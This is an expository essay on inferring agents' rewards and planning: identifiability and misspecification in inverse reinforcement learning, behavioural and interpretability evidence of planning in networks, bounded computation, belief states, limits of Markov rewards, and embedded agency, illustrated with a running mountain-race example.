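There is one such equation for every action in every state, and each state has only two unknowns, v(s) and ṽ(s). If the actions have sufficiently varied effects, the equations determine the reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect choices in an endless process. The two agents can differ in their discount factors, their transition rules or both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when the equations don't determine the reward. If shaping the reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second gives the same new reward,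 the observations can't rule that new reward out.

The agents also have to differ enough that small errors in the data don't change the answer much. In the stopping example, an error of 0.05 in the difference between the log odds changes the estimate of y by 0.125. If the discount factors were 0.90 and 0.89, the same error would change it by 5.

Observing one agent with a deadline is sometimes enough to identify its reward. With one step left, the agent's choices depend only on immediate rewards and the value of the final state, and its earlier choices add information about the future. Cao and colleagues prove that these choices identify the reward up to a constant if the reward function stays the same throughout, the value of the final state is known, and the agent's actions can sufficiently change how much time it spends in each state.

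More observations don't always help identify an agent's reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three agents, but shows that their behaviour can't reveal how the reward depends on variables that no action affects. For example, if a runner enjoys sunshine but can't influence the weather, this enjoyment never changes the runner's choices, so we can't infer it from them.

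#### The base policy remains hidden

These results assume a uniform base policy. With any other π0, the equation for a single agent becomes

β log π(a|s) = R(s,a) + β log π0(a|s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − v(s)

The reward R and the base policy π0 affect the agent's behaviour only through the sum R + β log π0. If both stay the same across environments, we can identify only this sum, however many agents we observe. Varying the environment can therefore separate present reward from future reward, but separating the reward from the base policy requires a known change in the reward or a measurement of the base policy.

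### What a wrong planner model costs

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which mistakes about the planner are harmless, considering three common models. An optimal agent takes only the best actions. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q∗/β), where Q∗ is the action's value if all later choices are optimal. A maximum-entropy agent also uses an exponential, but with values that account for the randomness of its own later choices.

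The optimality model works only if it describes the agent exactly. The Boltzmann model can be wrong about the agent and still yield a reward with the correct optimal policies, as long as the agent gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest. For the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models can each be wrong only about the temperature. That error multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number, so the ranking stays the same.

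The race is an example where the Boltzmann condition fails. At β = 1, the KL-penalised runner takes the ridge only 47% of the time because of the risk of a wrong turn later. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would infer from the log odds that the ridge is worth about 0.13 less than the forest. With perfect choices, the ridge is worth 0.25 more.

In all three models, any error in the discount factor or the transition rule can lead the observer to infer a reward that ranks policies incorrectly. Skalse and Abate showed in 2024 that even a small error does not guarantee a similar reward, although they had suggested in 2022 that it would presumably lead to one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the distance between rewards on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies identically and 1 is the maximum. However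 small the error in the discount factor, there is some true reward for which the inferred reward is at a distance of at least 0.5, provided that actions affect what happens next.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 is indifferent between 9,900 now and 10,000 at the next step. An observer who assumes γ = 0.98 thinks the later reward is worth only 9,800 now, and concludes that the agent gets an extra 100 from waiting. If the other rewards in the problem are around 1, this imaginary reward is far larger than any of them. An error of one percentage point in the probability of winning 10,000 has the same effect.

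Small errors in the observed policy can also lead to large errors in the inferred reward. At β = 1, an agent that gets 0.01 more reward from A than from B chooses A 50.25% of the time, while one that gets 0.01 more from B chooses A 49.75% of the time. An observer who confuses the two gets the preference backwards, though acting on this mistake would reduce the agent's reward by only 0.01.

These are worst cases, so we can't infer from them how inaccurate IRL usually is. Some restrictions on the reward remove the problem. For instance, if only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal. But published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so such errors are likely in practice. These errors matter less for imitation, where an inferred reward only has to reproduce the behaviour in the same environment.

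### Behavioural tests of goal-directedness

An observer can ask whether describing a system as wanting something helps to predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this idea into a calculation. It describes a system either as a "device", using a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an "agent", using the function it optimises, and then applies Bayes' rule to find the probability of each description from the system's behaviour.

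Suppose an object on a grid takes the only shortest route to one of 100 squares, passing through five kinds of surroundings with four possible moves in each. A randomly chosen goal would produce this route with probability 1/100, and a random rule for how to move in each kind of surroundings would produce it with probability 1/4⁵ = 1/1,024. If both descriptions were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now about 10 to 1 that the object is an agent. Suppose it then starts somewhere else and takes the only shortest route to the same square through five new kinds of surroundings. The same goal predicts this route, but a random rule would again produce it with probability only 1/1,024, so the odds rise to about 10,000 to 1. If the object instead turned right at every wall, the odds would favour the rule, because explaining its route by goals would seem to require a new goal after each turn.

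Orseau and colleagues illustrate the method with trajectories in a toy grid world. The answer always depends on which goals and rules the observer considers and how likely the observer thinks each one is before seeing the behaviour, which is why the paper's subtitle describes the definition as relative. The method also does not show how the system works, so a network that has memorised the best move in every position may count as an agent even if it never looks ahead.

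#### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

Matt MacDermott and colleagues propose a graded measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). For a chosen utility function U, they consider the maximum-entropy policies for U, which are the most random policies that achieve each given level of expected utility. They then ask how much better the best of these predicts the system than uniform guessing does:

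MEG = max over πU of E [ Σₜ ( log πU(aₜ|sₜ) − log 1/nₜ ) ]

Here πU is a maximum-entropy policy, nₜ is the number of available actions, and the average is over the system's actual behaviour. In the race, with winning as the utility, a runner who decides by tossing coins scores 0 and one who always wins scores 1.39.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility by a positive constant doesn't change the score, and that the score is zero for anything the system can't influence. In small grid worlds, the score fell as they made an optimal policy more random or its goal easier to achieve. When nobody knows the system's goal, they can compute the score by searching over many utility functions. They define utility over variables other than the actions, such as the states, to rule out the trivial "goal" of doing whatever the system does.

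The measure depends on its assumed planner, so it can underrate agents that plan in another way. For example, a runner who uses coin-toss rollouts always takes the forest. Maximum-entropy policies for winning take the forest at most about 53% of the time when later turns are uncertain, and never in the low-temperature limit, so this runner scores only 0.06. The measure also can't distinguish habit from planning. The agent with a 4:1 base policy and no difference in reward would score 0.19 for the goal of obtaining A, the same as the agent that wants A.

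#### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* defines agency by what a system would do if its actions had different effects. A rock might happen to be the ideal size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider, whereas an agent that wanted to reduce the flow would adapt. Applying this definition requires an intervention, or knowledge of what its effect would be, so it is closer to an outcome devaluation experiment than to the other two measures.

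The result depends on how much experience the system gets after the change. A runner with cached values would also adapt to a changed course after a few losses. A test for planning therefore has to measure the response before the system can learn from new results, as devaluation tests do.

### Plans inside trained networks

If two explanations fit the same behaviour, an observer can try to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confident behaviour, that his hand is better. Her action is the same in both cases, but one algorithm uses the cards and the other uses Bob's behaviour. We could tell which she was using by reading the algorithm only if we knew what its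 variables stood for. Researchers studying neural networks therefore try to decode what the internal activity represents, then alter that activity to check whether the network's behaviour changes.

#### Sokoban

Some of the best evidence comes from agents that play Sokoban. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network on rewards alone, without giving it a world model or a search procedure. It solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before its first move, as one would expect of a planner.

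In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for the plans by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. For each square, the probes had to predict how the agent would later step onto it and which way it would push a box from it. They succeeded, and their predictions improved as the network continued to compute. The researchers then added the pattern for a different route to the network's activity, and the agent often followed that route, even when it was longer than the one it would normally have taken. This shows that the decoded plan helps to cause the later moves. A probe alone couldn't show that, because a network can contain information it never uses.

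Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues reached a similar result in 2024 and found that the agent sometimes paced in circles on difficult levels, which gave it more time to compute. In 2025 they described part of the mechanism. Some channels in the network store the direction a box at each square will move. Connections between these channels extend a path forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, negative signals travel back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another path form. The connections also encode how each move changes a position, so the network has learned part of a transition model. This mechanism is stronger evidence of planning than a readable list of future moves, because it shows how the network builds and revises the list.

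#### Chess

In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero with its tree search turned off, so that the network had to choose a move in a single pass. In a set of puzzles that it solved but a weaker network didn't, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The researchers also replaced the network's activity on individual squares with activity from a slightly altered position. Replacing it on the square where a later move in the solution would end had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move, which shows that information about a future move influences the present one in these positions.

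The experiment doesn't show that the network compares many lines of play, as a tree search does, and its puzzles favour look-ahead. Diogo Cruz extended the work in 2025 and found signs that the network holds information about moves up to seven ahead and about alternative lines, but the results varied greatly between positions. Elias Sandmann and colleagues, also in 2025, found that middle layers of the network sometimes have the correct solution to a puzzle and later layers override it, so look-ahead is only one influence on the network's choice.

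This network is the base policy for Leela's tree search, so a base policy can itself look ahead. The boundary between the base policy and the planner therefore depends on which process the observer is trying to explain.

#### Rhymes

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a form of planning in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's activity down into features, patterns that they could often match to a word or idea. In one example, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, features for the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote one ending in "green".

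These interventions show that the model can choose a final word in advance and use it to shape the words before it. They don't show that it always plans its rhymes, or that it compares complete lines and picks the one with the highest reward. Poets choose words to prepare for a rhyme, so a model trained only to predict their text could learn to do the same. Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained further after learning to predict text, and the experiment examined only the finished model, so it doesn't show which stage produced the planning.

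## What the model takes as given

The formula π1 = Plan(π0, R, M) has no term for the time the planner takes. It also assumes that the agent knows which state it is in, that a fixed numerical reward R expresses what the agent wants, and that the world model M stays the same whatever policy the planner returns. Real agents often violate these assumptions. Researchers have found ways to relax each one, but doing so usually makes the planning problem much larger.

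### Thinking has a cost

A KL penalty depends on how precisely an agent chooses, regardless of how long the choice takes. In the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating thinking as a sequence of decisions. Each simulation or other computation is an action with a penalty, and the agent's beliefs are the state. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the final decision from performing it and continuing optimally, minus the penalties for all the computations involved. The agent keeps thinking while some computation has a positive value, then takes the action that looks best.

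*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) analyses this problem for simulations. Suppose the runner in the mountain race knows that she wins 3/4 of the time by taking the forest, but considers every winning probability from 0 to 1 equally likely for the ridge. Each simulated ridge race reduces the runner's reward by c. After s wins and f losses, her estimate for the ridge is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). A single win would raise it from 1/2 to 2/3, which is still below 3/4, so a runner who considers just one more simulation sees no benefit and takes the forest.

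Three wins in a row would raise the estimate to 4/5. This happens with probability 1/4 and improves the decision by 0.05, for an average gain of 0.0125. An agent that plans three simulations but stops at the first loss runs 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 simulations on average, so the plan is worthwhile if c is below 0.0068. Hay and colleagues prove that the short-sighted rule can stop too early but never too late, and that in problems like this one the optimal rule runs at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations, where λ is the value of the known option. With λ = 3/4 and c = 0.005, the limit is about 35.

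Other problems have no fixed limit on the number of simulations. Suppose the known option wins half the time and the other wins either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, with equal probability. For some penalties per simulation, the optimal rule is to stop only when simulated wins and losses differ by two. Each pair of simulations leaves them level with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so deliberation can last any length of time, although long runs are rare. An agent can therefore lose more by thinking than the decision is worth, because what it has already lost doesn't affect the value of the next simulation.

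Which option the agent should examine first can also depend on an option whose value it already knows. In an example from Hay and colleagues, option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5, option B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and examining either one to learn its value reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. The agent should examine A first if a third option is known to be worth 0, but B first if the third option is known to be worth 1.

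This theory exposes a weakness in UCT, an early selection rule for tree search. UCT comes from problems where every trial is a real action with a real reward, but simulating a bad action takes no more computation than simulating a good one. UCT therefore examines actions that look bad too rarely, and it has no criterion for when the planner should stop. Rules that Hay and colleagues based on the value of computation performed better in Go.

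#### Planning how much to plan

Choosing the best computation also takes computation, so an agent that planned how much to plan would then have to decide how much to think about that choice, and so on. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) calls this the regress problem and reviews two replies. One weakens the standard of rationality, and the other judges behaviour by the rationality of the process that produced it.

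A real agent has to stop the regress somewhere by following a rule for thinking that it doesn't deliberate about. It can learn this rule from experience, as Jensen and colleagues' maze network learned when a rollout was worth the delay. The rule is then a base policy for thinking. Under Russell's standard of bounded optimality, the best program is the one that performs best on the machine that has to run it. The designer, rather than the agent, then has to do the difficult search for that program, and the answer depends on the machine and the problems it will face.

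#### How people spend their planning time

In 2022, Frederick Callaway and colleagues compared people's planning with the optimal strategy. Participants moved a cartoon spider through a web of 17 locations, making three moves in each round. Every location except the start held −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, with equal probability. Participants could click on a location to reveal its points, but each click caused a three-second delay. The clicks made the steps of planning visible, and the delay gave participants a reason to limit them. Finding the optimal clicking strategy meant solving a decision problem with more than four billion states.

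In the first experiment, 95 people played 25 rounds each. On average, they earned 0.92 points less per round than the best strategy with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. The optimal model was the best fit for 45 people, and a model that always explores the most promising route so far was the best fit for another 41. This second model is close to optimal in this web.

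The researchers then changed where the large gains and losses were. People compared the first locations on different routes when these were near the start, but followed one route to its end before trying another when they were at the end. In a third experiment, participants could click on locations in any order, and those who knew that the largest amounts were at the end usually looked there first. But when points were equally variable everywhere, people preferred to work forwards. They had already revealed the preceding location for 92.4% of their clicks, compared with 75.5% for the optimal model.

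These results are good evidence that people adapt their planning to the problem. They are weaker evidence about planning in the head, because the screen displayed information that people would otherwise have had to remember, the webs were small and nothing happened by chance. The results also don't explain how people find good strategies. One obvious shortcut, looking only one computation ahead, described people's behaviour poorly.

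Felso's dissertation adds personal costs to the optimal model, such as a cost for looking far ahead. The resulting model explains people's planning better than simpler models do. But a flexible enough set of costs could make almost any way of planning look optimal, just as a flexible enough reward can explain any behaviour. The dissertation addresses this with an experiment that changes the costs.

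### Hidden facts and memory

A policy π(a|s) chooses an action from the current state alone, so the state has to include everything relevant. Consider the variant of the race where the winning turn on the ridge is equally likely to be left or right each day, but with a marshal at the start, instead of a signpost, who names the correct turn 80% of the time. A runner who chooses only by location wins half the races over the ridge, so the forest is better. A runner who remembers the marshal's advice wins 80% of the races over the ridge. The best turn therefore depends on the runner's history as well as location.

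Adding the whole history to the state makes the problem an MDP again, but 20 yes-or-no observations already give about a million histories. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, use a belief state instead, which gives the probability b(s) of each possible state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

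b′(s′) ∝ O(o|s′,a) Σₛ P(s′|s,a) b(s)

Here O(o|s′,a) is the probability of observing o after action a leads to s′. If the model is correct, the belief contains everything in the history that helps predict the future. It can therefore serve as the state of a new MDP, whose reward is the average of R(s,a) under the belief. The planner can use any of the earlier methods with b in place of s.

If b is the probability that the left turn wins, the value of the race is

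V(b) = max(b, 1 − b, 3/4)

The forest is the best choice unless the runner is at least 75% sure of the turn, so a marshal who is right 70% of the time is no help alone. Two such marshals who judge independently agree 58% of the time, and when they agree they are right 0.49/0.58 = 84% of the time. A runner who takes the ridge when they agree and the forest otherwise wins 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.75 = 80.5% of the time. A planner that uses beliefs will therefore look for a second opinion only because it leads to more wins.

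Kaelbling and colleagues use a harsher example to show how much an agent may need to remember. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Listening gives −1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. If the agent has heard the tiger once, opening the other door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. Under the best long-run policy, the agent listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. Opening the door on the side with fewer sounds then has an expected reward of about 6.7. If listening is only 65% accurate, the agent needs a difference of five.

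Exact planning with beliefs takes a lot of computation because a plan has to specify an action after every possible sequence of observations. The tiger problem has only three actions and two observations, yet 27 possible two-step plans and about 14 million four-step plans. An algorithm can discard most of them because they are never the best choice, but Kaelbling and colleagues still found their exact method impractical beyond roughly 15 states and 15 observations. An approximate method found a very good solution to a navigation problem with 89 states.

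Accurate beliefs also depend on a correct model of the observations. If the second marshal just repeats the first, their shared answer is right only 70% of the time. A runner who believes the marshals judge independently will take the ridge and win less often than by taking the forest.

### Goals that no reward expresses

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal can be described as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues examine the standard case, in which the reward depends only on the current state and action. They consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any such reward, and they give efficient algorithms for finding a reward when one exists.

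One of their examples is always moving in the same direction across a grid. A smaller version has two forks in a row, with both trails from the first fork leading to the second. The runner must turn the same way twice, and it doesn't matter which way. Write R₁ and R₂ for the rewards at the two forks. If left-left and right-right are both optimal, with total reward m, then

R₁(left) + R₂(left) = m

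R₁(right) + R₂(right) = m

Adding these equations and rearranging gives

[R₁(left) + R₂(right)] + [R₁(right) + R₂(left)] = 2m

The two forbidden routes therefore also average m, so they can't both be worse than the acceptable ones. The argument also rules out a suitable ranking of policies or trajectories. If the state at the second fork includes the first turn, a reward of 1 for repeating that turn solves the problem, but a designer has to know in advance what the state must include.

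#### What a reward requires

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), by Michael Bowling and colleagues, identifies the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. Four are the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms about preferences between lotteries:

- The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness).
- Its preferences don't form a cycle (transitivity).
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged (independence).
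- If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).

Together, these imply that the agent maximises the expected value of some utility function u. The fifth axiom concerns time. Let tA mean a transition t followed by the future A, and tB the same transition followed by B. For a constant discount factor γ, the agent must be indifferent between two lotteries. One gives tA with probability 1/(1 + γ) and otherwise B. The other gives tB with probability 1/(1 + γ) and otherwise A. Setting their expected utilities equal and multiplying by 1 + γ gives

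u(tA) + γu(B) = u(tB) + γu(A)

which rearranges to

u(tA) − γu(A) = u(tB) − γu(B)

Each side therefore has the same value whatever future follows t. If we call this value the reward r(t), then u(tA) = r(t) + γu(A), which has the form of the Bellman equation. The two-fork task violates the axiom because turning left first makes a later left turn better, while turning right first makes it worse.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can encode only goals whose values are comparable and commensurable. An agent that can't rank two outcomes violates completeness, and one that puts safety absolutely before winning violates continuity. Suppose a runner values a win at 1, a loss at 0 and an injury at −1,000. The runner will accept a risk of injury just under one in a thousand to turn a certain loss into a certain win. A larger penalty lowers the acceptable risk,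 but never to zero. This may not matter in practice if every real choice carries a risk above that threshold.

#### Conflicting and changing goals

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies three kinds of task that are often difficult to capture with Markovian rewards: tasks with several objectives, tasks that depend on attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do.

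As an example with several objectives, suppose two friends wait on different trails and the runner wants to treat them fairly, by maximising the smaller of their chances of a visit. The best policy is to toss a coin. But expected reward is an average over the two trails, so any reward that makes the coin toss optimal makes it equally good to visit the same friend every time. A KL-penalised planner with equal rewards and a coin-toss base policy would also toss a coin, but its fairness would come from the base policy.

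Attitudes to risk can make one reward depend on earlier ones. A runner who needs at least one win in two races gains nothing from a second win, so the state has to record the first result. A modal task might require the runner to stay able to return to the start. Climbing down a cliff is then acceptable only on a course with a ladder, even if the runner never uses it. A reward that depends only on the places the runner visits can't be right for courses both with and without a ladder.

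Goals can also change. If the change has a known cause, the state can include that cause. For example, it can include a rat's hunger, which can determine how much reward food brings. Changing goals are harder to model when an agent expects its future self to oppose its present goal. Suppose the runner wants to win but knows that, once on the ridge, they will prefer the losing turn. A planner that applies the present goal to both choices values the ridge at 1, so the runner takes the ridge and loses. A better planner treats the later choice as fixed and takes the forest. The problem is then a game between successive selves, and "improved policy" has no single meaning because a change that helps one self can harm the other.

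### Planners inside the world they model

In the standard model, the planner can consider any policy without affecting the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares this to playing a video game, where the player is outside the game and affects it only through the controls. A real agent is part of its world and smaller than it, so it can't hold a complete model of that world, including itself. Other parts of the world can also predict, copy or alter the agent.

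An agent that reasons about itself can go wrong even when choosing between $5 and $10. Suppose it chooses by proving what would follow from each action. If it proves that it will take the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in formal logic, because its first half is false. This gives the agent a reason to take the $5, which makes the proof correct. An ordinary planner avoids this error because its model lets it try both actions as if it were free to take either.

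AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every computable world, also treats its own actions as coming from outside those worlds. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to prove the failures that critics attribute to this approach. They focus on a variant that predicts its actions and observations together, so modelling its own behaviour may not be enough to solve the problem.

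#### When the world responds to the policy

Newcomb's problem is the best-known example of a world that responds to an agent's choice before the agent makes it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a version in which the agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both gives $1,000 more. But agents who take only the opaque box usually end up much richer, and philosophers disagree about which choice is rational.

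Suppose the predictor knows the agent's policy but not how its random choices will turn out. It runs a copy of the policy and fills the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. If the policy takes one box with probability p, its expected return in dollars is

J(p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 1. With the policy held fixed, however, the action values are

Q(one box) = 1,000,000p

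Q(both boxes) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Policy iteration therefore switches to taking both boxes from any starting policy. If the starting policy is to toss a coin, the switch lowers the agent's expected return from $500,500 to $1,000. In an MDP, the policy improvement theorem would rule out such a fall. Its proof subtracts one policy's Bellman equation from another's, and the rewards cancel only if they are the same under both policies.

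In 2021, James Bell and colleagues proved that an agent that learns action values in an environment of this kind can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one given how the environment responds to that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy takes both boxes. They also showed that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that learning agents can't always settle on one.

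This can happen when a hostile rival in the mountains blocks each trail with the same probability that the runner's policy gives it. Suppose the runner gets a reward of 1 for finding a trail open. The best policy is to toss a coin, which succeeds half the time. But a runner who takes the ridge 60% of the time finds that the forest is open more often and switches to it completely. The rival then blocks the forest, so the runner switches to the ridge, and the cycle repeats with no successes. A KL penalty can prevent this. A planner that keeps reweighting the same coin-toss base policy by the latest action values settles on the coin toss when β is above 1/2.

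The result also depends on what the predictor responds to. If it predicts each choice in Newcomb's problem with 99% accuracy, agents who take one box average $990,000 and those who take both average $11,000. An agent that learns from these averages will take one box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that standard learning algorithms learned the action with the highest expected utility in a version of the problem about a robot.

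A planner can avoid the failure by choosing a whole policy to maximise J directly. The slope of J(p) is 1,000,000 − 1,000, where the first term is the policy's effect on the prediction. The action values include only the −1,000. But the planner can no longer use the Bellman equation to improve the policy one state at a time, and a problem with 20 forks and two turns at each has about a million deterministic policies. The planner also has to know how the world would respond to policies that the agent has never followed.

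An environment can even respond to what an agent would have done in a different past. In an example from *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the environment simulates the agent on a copy of its history with every reward changed to zero. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it would have acted the same way, and −1 otherwise. An agent that never reacts to reward always gets 1. An agent that works out the rule from its rewards may fail, because it wouldn't have done so in the simulated history.

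These examples are artificial, but people and programs do respond to one another's policies. Researchers beat superhuman Go programs by training opponents against those particular programs. A planner can treat such an opponent as part of a fixed world only while the opponent isn't adapting.

### Where the agent ends

The model also requires a boundary between the agent and its world. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They argue that any measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, because the properties that philosophers consider essential to agency also depend on one. For example, we can't say whether a thermostat is an agent until we choose a frame.

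Suppose the runner writes the marshal's advice in a notebook. If the notebook is part of the agent, the runner's choice on the ridge depends on memory. If it is part of the world, the same choice is a response to the present state, which includes the note.

Some boundaries are more useful than others, which is consistent with the argument of Abel and colleagues. If the runner might lose the notebook, treating the notebook as part of the world makes that risk explicit, so the planner can consider whether to make a copy. Once we have chosen a boundary, the effect of losing the notebook is a matter of fact, which we can test by experiment.
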